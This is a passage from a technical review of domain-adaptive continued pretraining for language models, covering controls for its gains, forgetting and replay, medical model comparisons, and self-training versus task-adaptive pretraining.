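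This is good evidence that test exposure doesn't explain the gains in small experiments. Dubey used at most 500 texts and two passes, so a hundred passes over a test set could still have a different effect. Gururangan and colleagues avoided the problem in their TAPT runs by using only training text. Dubey's comparison also can't separate the remaining explanations, because both copies trained on the same number of task texts, with the same topic and format.

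### Controls from 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues' experiment helps separate the effect of the amount of training from the effect of the text used. They trained one climate language model on 1.28 billion tokens of academic and news text and another on about 5 billion tokens of climate-related web pages. After three passes over each dataset, before the learning rate began to fall, the academic model scored 75.3 and the web model 73.2, compared with 73.5 for the starting model. The web model had trained on about four times as much text as the academic model and its weights had moved much further, but it hadn't improved on the starting model's score.

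The academic model's 1.8-point gain also can't come from a falling learning rate, which was a possible explanation for the climate results. Both models scored 74.4 after the final phase of training, in which the rate falls, so the advantage of academic text didn't last. A ModernBERT that completes this phase on general text would be a natural control for extra training, but Yu and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because its extra training would make the effect of domain text harder to isolate.

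Two other studies suggest that more training on relevant text often adds little and can lower scores. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 domain examples, then repeated the run with ten times as many passes. The average score rose only from 68.7 to 69.5, and several tasks got worse. *FormBench* (2026), a test of searching patents for chemical formulations, reports flat or slightly lower scores after DAPT on about 50 million tokens. With about 800 million tokens, one model's ranking score fell from 0.147 to 0.008.

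Peña and Herbold controlled the training budget more carefully than most studies do, matching models by tokens in one comparison and by compute in another. But they compared continued pretraining with training from scratch, so we can't tell from their results whether the same amount of training on other text would have worked as well.

Shuffled-text controls are more common outside continued pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) pretrained models on artificial sequences generated by simple rules, then fine-tuned them to predict a molecular property. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence preserved its length and token counts but removed the benefit for all five kinds of sequence. The structure of the sequences must therefore have mattered, though artificial sequences have no domain content.

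Models can also learn more slowly from damaged text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) pretrained BERT models on words with rearranged letters. After 2 million steps, one nearly matched a control trained on normal text. A model that looks worse after a short run on shuffled text may therefore catch up later, so a fair test should compare the models at several points in training.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

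A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same pretrained model and change only the text used for continued pretraining. ChemProt is a convenient example because text on most other subjects rarely mentions chemicals and proteins. Sentiment would be harder to isolate because hotel reviews contain praise and blame, as movie reviews do.

| Text for continued pretraining | Example for ChemProt | What it shares with the task text |
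|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Unrelated text | Passages from novels | Amount of training |
| Same format, other topics | Economics abstracts of equal length | Amount of training, length and layout |
| Shuffled task text | ChemProt abstracts with the words in random order | Amount of training, length and vocabulary |
| Task text | New ChemProt abstracts, without labels | Everything |

If $A$ is the average score after fine-tuning, the total gain splits into three parts:

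$$A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{unrelated}}-A_{\text{none}})+(A_{\text{format}}-A_{\text{unrelated}})+(A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{format}}).$$

The first part estimates the effect of extra training, the second the effect of format, and the third the effect of content. For example, if a model scored 80 with no extra pretraining, 80.5 with unrelated text, 82 with text in the same format and 85 with task text, the parts would be 0.5, 1.5 and 3 points. Unrelated text can do harm, so another group of runs should use more of the model's original pretraining text. A further group could train on unlabeled test texts to measure the effect of test exposure, as in Dubey's experiment.

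A model can still learn to track sentiment from a review whose words have been shuffled, because words like "great" and "wonderful" still appear together. *Shuffled OPSD* (2026), a study of models learning from their own outputs, includes a stricter version that pools the words from all the training problems and redistributes them at random. This keeps the word counts of the whole corpus but breaks the link between words from the same text. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) combines word-order shuffling with a separate change that swaps words within the same part of speech, which keeps sentences looking grammatical but disrupts their meaning. Comparing these versions would help show whether a gain depends on vocabulary, on which words occur together, or on the sentences themselves.

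Runs that compare domain text with other text should use the same number of steps, total tokens and distinct tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) kept the total amount of high-quality text fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats. For code and medical text, loss on held-out text rose noticeably as the share of repeats grew. A small task corpus repeated 100 times is therefore not equivalent to the same number of fresh tokens from elsewhere. The runs should also use the same learning-rate schedule, and each type of text should get equal tuning. Otherwise, a researcher could choose settings that suit the task text and mistake the resulting advantage for an effect of its content.

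The experiment also needs many pretraining runs, not just many fine-tuning seeds. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 2 points, the difference between the means of two groups of $n$ runs has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/n}$. With five runs per group, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is too large to detect most of the gains from DAPT. With 32 per group, it falls to 0.5 points.

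None of the studies above includes all these groups, and the weak-to-strong experiment by Burns and colleagues on preference data also lacks an unrelated-text control. Dubey's design would be a good place to start because its main experiment needs little compute, about five days on one modest graphics processor. Adding equal-sized samples of another task's text, unrelated text and shuffled text would roughly double the work.

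## Forgetting, and results on large language models

Continued pretraining can damage a model's existing abilities. This matters little for a review classifier but a great deal for a general assistant that must also answer medical questions. It also makes results on large language models harder to interpret, because researchers usually test these models with prompts, and a model can learn about a domain while getting worse at answering prompts.

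### Why narrow training damages other abilities

A language model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each subject. Training on court opinions changes weights that the model also uses for arithmetic and conversation, and the loss on court opinions contains no penalty for the harm. Suppose general pretraining has left the weights $\theta$ near a low point of the general loss. If continued pretraining moves them by $\Delta$, the general loss becomes roughly

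$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the general loss curves in each direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction does about four times the damage, while moving in a direction where the general loss is flat does almost none.

The learning rate affects how far the weights move. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of pretraining and then lower it slowly, often to a tenth of its peak. A model learns new text slowly at that final rate, so researchers often raise the rate again, a step called re-warming.

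Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured the effect of re-warming the learning rate alone. They took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and continued training it on the Pile. Re-warming to the original peak rate raised the loss on held-out Pile text by up to 0.1 nats. When they instead continued training on SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, the loss on the Pile rose by up to 0.35. With twice the peak rate, the increases were 0.2 and 0.45. The change of text therefore added about 0.25 in both cases, and re-warming accounted for the rest.

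Instruction-following is vulnerable for another reason. Assistants learn it late in training, from example requests and answers. Journal articles contain few requests followed by short answers, so further training on them can weaken a model's tendency to answer requests.

### Replay and the learning-rate schedule

A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier pretraining text into the new text. If $r$ is the share of old text and $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the text-prediction loss on an example $x$, the mixed loss is

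$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{new}}}[\ell_\theta(x)]+r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{old}}}[\ell_\theta(x)].$$

Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a run of 100 billion tokens with 5 percent replay contains 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. They continued training the Pile model on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Before this training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

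| Share of replay | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both together | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

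Without replay, training on German lowered the typical probability of the correct next token in the Pile from about 11 percent to 3 percent. Replaying 1 percent of old text prevented about half of the rise in loss on the Pile and raised the loss on German by only 0.01. Replaying 25 percent prevented nearly 90 percent of the rise and raised the loss on German by 0.05.

A made-up example with a single weight shows how a small amount of old text can greatly reduce forgetting. Let the domain loss be $0.01(\theta-1)^2$ and the general loss be $\theta^2$, so the weight matters much more for general text than for domain text. Training on domain text alone moves the weight from 0 to 1, which raises the general loss by 1. With 1 percent replay, the weight settles near 0.5, where the general loss has risen by only 0.25 and the domain loss is 0.0025 above its minimum. Replay raises the domain loss little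 when the two kinds of text depend on different weights. If both depend strongly on the same weight, replay can lower the general loss only by raising the domain loss.

Replay also limited the drop in English benchmark scores. The model's average on English tasks fell from 34.0 to 29.2 percent after training on German without replay, but only to 32.5 percent with 25 percent replay. Its score on a German test of choosing the right ending for a passage was almost the same without replay (31.2) as with it (31.0). Training a 10-billion-parameter model on SlimPajama raised its loss on the Pile by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5 percent replay.

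Skipping re-warming caused the least forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new text. Raising the learning rate and then lowering it again over the whole run gave the best results on new text. A higher peak increased both learning and forgetting. Varying the length of the initial rise from zero to 2 percent of the run made little difference after 50 billion tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried holding the rate constant between datasets and lowering it only when they wanted a finished model. This avoided re-warming and caused negligible forgetting, but they tested it only on successive portions of the same collection.

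These results come from single runs with at least 200 billion new tokens, whereas the DAPT runs of 2020 used 2 to 8 billion per domain. The best share of replay for a small domain corpus could be quite different. Replay also requires the original pretraining text, which developers of downloadable models often don't release, so researchers may have to substitute other general text.

### Prompting and fine-tuning can disagree

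Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, found that DAPT can lower a model's scores when it is prompted but raise them after fine-tuning. They continued training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a next-token model, on raw text from biomedicine, finance or law. After fine-tuning on labeled data, the adapted models scored 2.3 points higher than the original in biomedicine, 1.0 higher in finance and 3.4 higher in law. With prompting alone, they scored 2.5 points lower in biomedicine, 1.0 lower in finance and 0.8 higher in law.

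Cheng and colleagues call the harm to prompting drastic, which is too strong for these averages, though some individual drops were large. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, fell from 59.6 to 52.6 percent. On ChemProt, the prompted score fell by 4.8 points, whereas DAPT had raised a fine-tuned RoBERTa's score by 2.3 points.

They think DAPT added domain knowledge but weakened the model's ability to respond to prompts, perhaps because text from one domain contains fewer kinds of questions and answers. When they tested domain knowledge directly, scores rose by only 0.4 points in biomedicine and 0.6 in law. This is weak evidence that DAPT added knowledge, and the fine-tuning gains are better evidence. Someone who plans to fine-tune on labels can accept some loss of prompting ability, because fine-tuning also trains the model to answer.

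### Rewriting raw text as exercises

To preserve prompting ability, Cheng and colleagues turned each raw text into a reading exercise. A program searched the text for patterns and added questions and answers after it:

- The title becomes the answer to a request for a summary.
- Two sentences joined by "Therefore" become a question about whether the first implies the second, with the answer "Yes". "However" gives the answer "No".
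- A sentence with more than three specialist words becomes the answer to a request for a sentence that uses them.
- The end of the text becomes the answer to a request to complete it.

The answers require no human labeling, but they are only approximate. For example, the program would label the first sentence of "The drug blocks the enzyme. However, blood pressure did not fall" as contradicting the second, although it neither implies the second nor rules it out. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem for some tasks by asking the model to write a sentence instead of choosing a label.

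They also mixed in general instructions, which are example requests and answers on many subjects. The table shows average scores with prompts alone.

| Text for continued pretraining | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw domain text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Raw domain text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
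| Exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| Exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

Training on the exercises gave better results than training on raw text in every domain, but in biomedicine it only brought the model back to its original score. In finance and law, general instructions without any domain text did better than the exercises. Adding the exercises to the instructions gained 4.0 points in biomedicine, 1.2 in finance and 0.7 in law, so most of the improvement in finance and law probably came from practice at following instructions. After fine-tuning on labels, the models trained on exercises also beat those trained on raw text in all three domains.

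*TransformLLM* (Arbel, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2024) uses a language model instead of fixed patterns to rewrite legal text as exercises. This allows more varied questions, but the model can add knowledge that isn't in the legal text, so a gain might not come from that text alone.

### Training few or added parameters

Another way to limit forgetting is to leave most of the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LLaMA-Pro inserts new layers at regular intervals and trains only those.

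Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, chose where to add layers by measuring which parts of the model matter least for general ability. Their method works as follows:

1. Bypass each layer in turn and measure how much the loss on general text rises.
2. Duplicate the layers whose removal does the least harm. Set the output weights of each copy to zero, so the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the original.
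3. Divide each copied layer into units and estimate the importance $I_U$ of each unit $U$ for general text.
4. Train the copies on domain text, giving each unit the learning rate $2(1-I_U)$ times the base rate. A unit with importance 0.9 then learns at 0.2 times the base rate, and one with importance 0.1 at 1.8 times. Update the importance estimates periodically during training.

They compared this method with the alternatives on the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The figures below are averages calculated from their results after training on medical text. In each pair, the first figure is accuracy on two general tests and the second is accuracy on three medical tests.

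| Method | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 / 60.4 | 79.5 / 78.1 | 58.1 / 46.9 |
| Training all weights | 61.1 / 59.6 | 76.4 / 80.1 | 55.3 / 62.5 |
| All weights, with replay | 62.2 / 59.5 | 76.7 / 80.1 | 57.3 / 62.2 |
| LoRA | 58.5 / 55.5 | 79.1 / 78.9 | 57.2 / 54.4 |
| LLaMA-Pro | 62.7 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 79.2 | 57.4 / 53.7 |
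| ADEPT | 64.8 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 81.6 | 58.5 / 63.3 |

Training all the weights lowered general accuracy by about 3 points in each model. ADEPT kept it close to the original level and gave the highest medical score in all of them. LoRA protected general ability in the two larger models but lowered it by 6 points in the smallest, so training few parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting. Replay helped less with the Qwen3 models than Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest, possibly because the replayed text differed from their original training data.

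The medical gains can't all be credited to unlabeled text, because the training data appears to include questions with answers and instructions as well as ordinary documents. Nearly all of Llama 3's gain came from two Chinese medical tests. On the English test, training all the weights added only 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also removed the layer-copying step to show that it was necessary, but this check is hard to trust because all five scores they report for the smallest model are identical to its LoRA scores.

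Continued pretraining can have unpredictable effects on how well a model performs when prompted. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of two Qwen3 models on mathematical text, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 70.0 to 80.2 percent, while the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 69.1 to 61.0 percent. They did not fine-tune the adapted models on labels afterward, so we can't tell whether the smaller model had lost mathematical ability or had become worse at responding to the prompts.

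### Medical models against their own base models

The strongest challenge to DAPT for large language models comes from medicine, where many groups have released adapted models. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared each of seven medical language models with the model it was adapted from. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024.

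Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's score, so Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt separately for each model. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 formats and 10 sets of worked examples and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or loss only if the 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

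For example, suppose that on a test of 200 questions, the medical model alone is right on 22 and the base model alone is right on 14. The medical model leads by 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(22+14)/200-0.04^2}{200}}\approx 0.030.$$

The interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, so this counts as a tie, although it would count as a win on accuracy alone.

With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. With no worked examples, they won 9.4 percent. When Jeong and colleagues gave both models the prompt that suited the medical model and ignored statistical uncertainty, the win rate rose to 70.5 percent. An unfair prompt and the lack of a statistical test can therefore create most of an apparent benefit.

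All these results come from prompting alone. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) also tested fine-tuning on labels, which is closer to the use considered here. After this fine-tuning, the adapted models won 53.8 percent of the comparisons on medical knowledge questions and tied the rest. The average gain was 1.6 points, similar to the gains the 2026 studies found for BERT-style models.

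Some of the ten models in this follow-up had also trained on instructions or medical questions, so they don't test DAPT alone. Four had trained only on medical articles and guidelines, according to the follow-up's list of training sources. With three worked examples in the prompt, these four won 6 of 52 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 26. After fine-tuning, they won 11 of 16 and lost none. The fine-tuning tests left out nine subjects that had too few training examples, but the contrast agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found.

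One of the four, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, is a chat assistant further trained on biomedical articles. When prompted with questions about clinical notes, it often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text, and it did worse than its base model on all eight datasets. When the researchers restricted both models to outputting answer letters, it did better on four datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Much of its failure was therefore in how it answered, though the lack of clear prompting instructions may also have contributed.

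Jeong and colleagues used full training sets, so their fine-tuning results provide little evidence about scarce labels. Their statistical test accounts only for variation from the choice of test questions, so another pretraining or fine-tuning run could change some of the wins and ties. They suggest that the gains are small because the base models had probably already trained on many of the same medical articles.

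On questions about clinical notes, fine-tuned medical models won 6.7 percent of the comparisons and tied 90.7 percent. The four models trained on articles and guidelines won none. Clinical notes are full of shorthand and grammatical errors that published articles rarely contain, so a corpus from the right field can still be a poor match for the task.

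## Continued pretraining compared with self-training when labels are scarce

Self-training is another way to use unlabeled text when labels are scarce. If a researcher has 20 labeled reviews and thousands of unlabeled ones, a classifier trained on the 20 labels predicts labels for the rest. A model then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. Studies disagree about whether self-training works better than continued pretraining and whether combining them helps. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how accurate the first pseudo-labels are and how the later training uses them.

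### How self-training works

Shi, Tonolini and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Fine-tune a model, the teacher $F$, on the labeled examples $L$.
2. Use the teacher to predict a label for each unlabeled text in $U$.
3. Train a new model, the student $G$, on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

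The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}=\sum_{(x,y)\in L}\ell\big(y,G(x)\big)+\sum_{u\in U}\ell\big(F(u),G(u)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the student gives a high probability to the label it is trained on. A pseudo-label can be hard, meaning just the most likely class, or soft, meaning the teacher's probabilities for all the classes.

Many newer versions use only confident guesses and train on altered copies of the text. The best-known is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) introduced in *FixMatch* for images. One network is both teacher and student, and it renews its guesses at every training step. For a batch of $B$ unlabeled examples, the loss is

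$$\ell_s+\lambda_u\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\big[\max(q_i)\ge\tau\big]\,H(\hat q_i,p_i).$$

Here $\ell_s$ is the loss on the labeled examples and $\lambda_u$ is the weight on the unlabeled ones. The network assigns class probabilities $q_i$ to a lightly altered copy of an example and $p_i$ to a heavily altered copy. The pseudo-label $\hat q_i$ is the most likely class under $q_i$, and $H$ is the loss for predicting it from the heavily altered copy. Shi and colleagues made altered copies of text by back-translation, which means translating it into another language and back.

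Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.95. If the network gives a review a 97 percent chance of being positive and gives the back-translated copy 80 percent, the review adds $-\ln 0.80=0.22$ to the sum. Training then raises the 80 percent. If the network had given the original only 90 percent, the review would have added nothing. *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* (2023) points out that a high threshold makes the pseudo-labels more accurate but leaves much of the unlabeled data unused.

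Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) learns from the text alone. If a researcher wanted to sort the same reviews by sentiment and also by genre, TAPT would produce the same adapted model for both tasks. Self-training would produce a different model for each, because it also learns from the current classifier's guesses. These guesses direct the training toward the task, but wrong ones can make the model worse.

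### Confirmation bias

In self-training, a model that learns from its own mistakes can become more certain of them. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

Suppose 100 sarcastic reviews look alike to the model. All are negative, but only one has a label. The teacher gives each a 60 percent chance of being positive, so all 99 unlabeled reviews get a hard pseudo-label of "positive". The student has 99 positive labels and one negative label for reviews it can't tell apart, so its loss is lowest when it gives "positive" a probability of 99 percent. In the next round, it labels the same reviews positive again with near certainty, although there is no new evidence.

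With soft pseudo-labels, the student's loss would be lowest at $0.99\times 60\% = 59.4\%$, so the mistake would remain but wouldn't grow. A confidence threshold of 95 percent would also have kept these reviews out of the first round. The threshold wouldn't have helped if the teacher's initial confidence had been 96 percent, and a network fine-tuned on a handful of labels can have very high confidence in wrong answers.

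Thresholds can also add to the problem. If the teacher is confident only about positive reviews, then only positive pseudo-labels pass the threshold, and the student learns to label nearly everything positive. Two successors to FixMatch are designed to prevent this. FlexMatch adjusts the threshold for each class separately, and AdaMatch also adjusts the overall balance of the predicted classes.

### TAPT against five self-training methods

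Shi and colleagues compared TAPT with five self-training methods on five datasets, all with RoBERTa-base. They drew five random samples of labeled examples per setting, gave every method the same samples, and used the rest of the training set as unlabeled text. The table shows average F1 scores for three of the five self-training methods. It leaves out FlexMatch and Dash, which mostly scored close to FixMatch or AdaMatch. VAT makes small changes to the input and trains the network to keep its prediction the same.

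| Dataset | Labels | Fine-tuning only | TAPT | VAT | FixMatch | AdaMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: long movie reviews | 20 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| IMDb | 100 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| SST-2: sentences from movie reviews | 40 | 74.7 | 82.6 | 75.0 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
| SST-2 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 66.4 | 83.1 |
| AG News: 4 topics | 40 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
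| AG News | 200 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| Amazon: 5 product ratings | 250 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Amazon | 1,000 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Yahoo: 10 topics | 500 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 68.0 |
| Yahoo | 2,000 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |

TAPT scored highest in five of the ten settings, and a self-training method in the other five. Self-training was clearly better on IMDb, where AdaMatch scored 94.4 with 20 labels, slightly more than RoBERTa fine-tuned on all 23,000 labels (93.9).

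On SST-2 with 40 labels, FixMatch halved the score. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label scores 33 on two balanced classes, so most of the FixMatch runs had probably collapsed to a single answer. (Shi and colleagues describe 33 as the score for random guessing, but random guesses would score about 50.)

A researcher with 40 labels has too few to test which method suits the dataset, so a method's average score matters as well as its best. Over the ten settings, TAPT averaged 77.8, VAT 76.6 and fine-tuning alone 74.8. The other four self-training methods averaged between 70.7 and 73.8, largely because they scored poorly on SST-2. TAPT scored below fine-tuning alone only on AG News with 40 labels, by 0.6 points, which is less than the typical spread between samples.

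These results also bear on whether TAPT helps more when labels are scarce. In the 2020 experiment with RCT, using fewer labeled examples also meant less text for TAPT, whereas Shi and colleagues kept the text fixed. On IMDb, TAPT added 3.6 points with 20 labels, 2.2 with 100 and 0.1 with all of them. On Amazon, it added 5.3 points with 250 labels, 3.4 with 1,000 and 0.6 with all of them, but it made almost no difference with 20 labels, or four per rating.

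### Small amounts of unlabeled text

With very few labels, more unlabeled text could make self-training worse. With four IMDb labels, FlexMatch scored 57.3 when given 10 unlabeled reviews and 33.4 when given 500. With the same four labels and 500 unlabeled reviews, TAPT scored 63.4 and fine-tuning alone scored 58.2. TAPT's advantage is uncertain, because the fine-tuning score ranged from 58.2 to 65.6 across experiments that differed only in unlabeled text, which fine-tuning doesn't use.

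On IMDb with 100 unlabeled reviews, FlexMatch scored 49.0 with 10 labels and 85.5 with 20, which equaled TAPT. On SST-2, FlexMatch needed more than 40 labels to match TAPT. Both datasets test movie sentiment, but SST-2's sentences are shorter and vaguer, so FlexMatch's first guesses at the labels are probably worse.

Self-training also did poorly when labels were more plentiful but unlabeled text was scarce. Shi and colleagues made 66 comparisons of this kind using FlexMatch and AdaMatch, and self-training scored below fine-tuning alone in half of them. TAPT never scored below it in 33 comparisons, though the count leaves out the smallest number of labels on each dataset. Self-training needed more unlabeled text to beat fine-tuning as the number of labels grew. On Amazon, it needed about 5,000 unlabeled reviews with 100 labels and about 100,000 with 10,000 labels.

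### Unlabeled text from another source

Shi and colleagues then took the unlabeled text from a different dataset. These scores are for 200 labels.

| Labels and test set | Unlabeled text | Fine-tuning only | TAPT | FlexMatch | AdaMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 90.3 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| IMDb | Amazon | 90.3 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 86.8 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
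| SST-2 | IMDb | 86.8 | 89.1 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| SST-2 | Amazon | 86.8 | 89.4 | 61.8 | 56.0 |

For SST-2, the longer reviews from IMDb and Amazon were at least as useful to TAPT as SST-2's own sentences, but they lowered self-training's score by more than 24 points. A classifier trained on short sentences may mislabel long reviews, and self-training then trains it on those wrong labels. Amazon and IMDb reviews are more alike, and with that pair self-training kept a small lead over TAPT.

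In another experiment, the labels came from one movie dataset, and both the unlabeled text and the test set came from the other. FlexMatch and AdaMatch fell to about 33, even though AdaMatch was designed to handle differences between training and test data. TAPT did about as well as it had with matching data. Its SST-2 score was even higher with 200 IMDb labels (89.7) than with 200 SST-2 labels (88.6), perhaps because a label on a full review gives the model more to learn from.

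### Using both methods

Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2021), in *Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding*, reached a more favorable conclusion about self-training. They ran TAPT on BERT, fine-tuned the result to make a teacher, then ran up to three rounds of self-training on the same text with soft pseudo-labels. They used labels for 1 percent of each training set, about 140 to 1,050 examples. These are the scores for BERT-base.

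| Task | Fine-tuning only | TAPT | Self-training | TAPT, then self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment | 87.3 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| QNLI: whether a sentence answers a question | 79.1 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence implies another | 57.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 60.9 |
| QQP: duplicate questions | 71.3 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| CoNLL 2003: names in text | 78.8 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
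| MultiWOZ: details mentioned in dialogues | 75.6 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 80.2 |

TAPT alone gained 2.2 points on average, self-training alone gained 1.5, and the two together gained 3.6, nearly the sum of the separate gains. Results with BERT-large were similar. A one-point difference on SST-2 is within the margin of error for its 872-sentence test set, but the same pattern across six datasets is harder to explain by chance.

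In an extra experiment on SST-2, TAPT helped self-training much more by improving the teacher's pseudo-labels than by giving the student better starting weights. With only 67 labels, self-training without TAPT reached 74.1 percent accuracy. Starting the student from the TAPT weights, but with the same pseudo-labels from an ordinary BERT teacher, raised accuracy only to 75.4 percent. Pseudo-labels from a TAPT teacher raised it to 85.7 percent.

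The TAPT model scored 84.5 when fine-tuned on the 67 true labels alone. Adding tens of thousands of poor pseudo-labels lowered its score by about 9 points, to 75.4.

Shi and colleagues tried the same combination with FlexMatch and AdaMatch on Yahoo questions, and self-training usually reduced TAPT's gains. With 500 labels, TAPT alone scored 68.8, and adding AdaMatch lowered the score to 68.2. With 10 labels and 500,000 unlabeled questions, TAPT alone scored 27.3, and adding FlexMatch lowered the score to 2.5, close to the 1.8 that a classifier would score by always predicting the same topic.

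Wang, Lin and Lin (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Pre-training and Self-training*, also conclude that self-training adds nothing to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Their result has little bearing on TAPT, because they use "pretraining" to mean BERT's original general training. Most of their tests also used thousands of labels. On IMDb, with 15,000 labels, fine-tuned BERT was 88.8 percent accurate, and self-training with BERT as the first teacher lowered this to 85.5 percent. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 65.8 to 45.0 percent.

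These losses probably occurred because Wang and colleagues reset each student to random weights. The reset was meant to stop errors from building up between rounds, but it also discarded everything BERT had learned except what the pseudo-labels could pass on. When they started each student from BERT's weights instead, self-training improved on fine-tuned BERT. The paper's summary of its findings leaves out this exception.

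The three studies set up self-training differently:

| Study | Pretraining tested | Student's starting weights | Pseudo-labels | Result of adding self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | TAPT | TAPT model, then the previous student | Soft, for all the text | Better on all six datasets |
| Shi and colleagues | TAPT | TAPT model | Mostly confident guesses, renewed during training | Worse in 10 of 11 comparisons on Yahoo |
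| Wang and colleagues | General pretraining | Random | The most confident guesses first, then more each round | Worse, but better when students started from BERT |

SST-2 gives the closest comparison between the first two studies. Li and colleagues' self-training without TAPT raised accuracy by 2 points with 67 labels. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, FixMatch lowered the score by 37 points with 40 labels and by 18 with 100. This difference is consistent with the example of the sarcastic reviews, in which soft pseudo-labels preserve a mistake and hard ones magnify it. Li and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed within a round, so a student's new errors couldn't immediately affect its own pseudo-labels. But the studies also used different models, and neither varied these features one at a time.

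### Putting pseudo-labels into the training text

Shi and Lipani (2023), in *Don't Stop Pretraining? Make Prompt-based Fine-tuning Powerful Learner*, combine the two ideas in another way. Their method, prompt-based continued pretraining, prepares a model for prompt-based fine-tuning, where it fills in a label word in a template. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on the labeled examples, using the template.
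2. Use it to guess the label of each unlabeled text.
3. Write each text into the template with the label word filled in, such as "The script was painfully dull. It was terrible." Labeled examples get their true label.
4. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model and continue its masked training on these texts.
5. Fine-tune that copy on the true labels, using the template.

If the mask falls on "terrible", the model practices the task on a guessed label, while if it falls on "dull", the model can use the guessed label as a clue to the missing word. The method uses the pseudo-labels only once, in the pretraining text, and the final stage uses only true labels. This should limit confirmation bias, though a wrong guess can still affect what the model learns in step 4.

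Shi and Lipani tested the method on RoBERTa-large with 16 labels per class. The averages below are calculated from their results with hand-written or automatically generated templates.

| Tasks | Fine-tuning only | TAPT | Prompt-based continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
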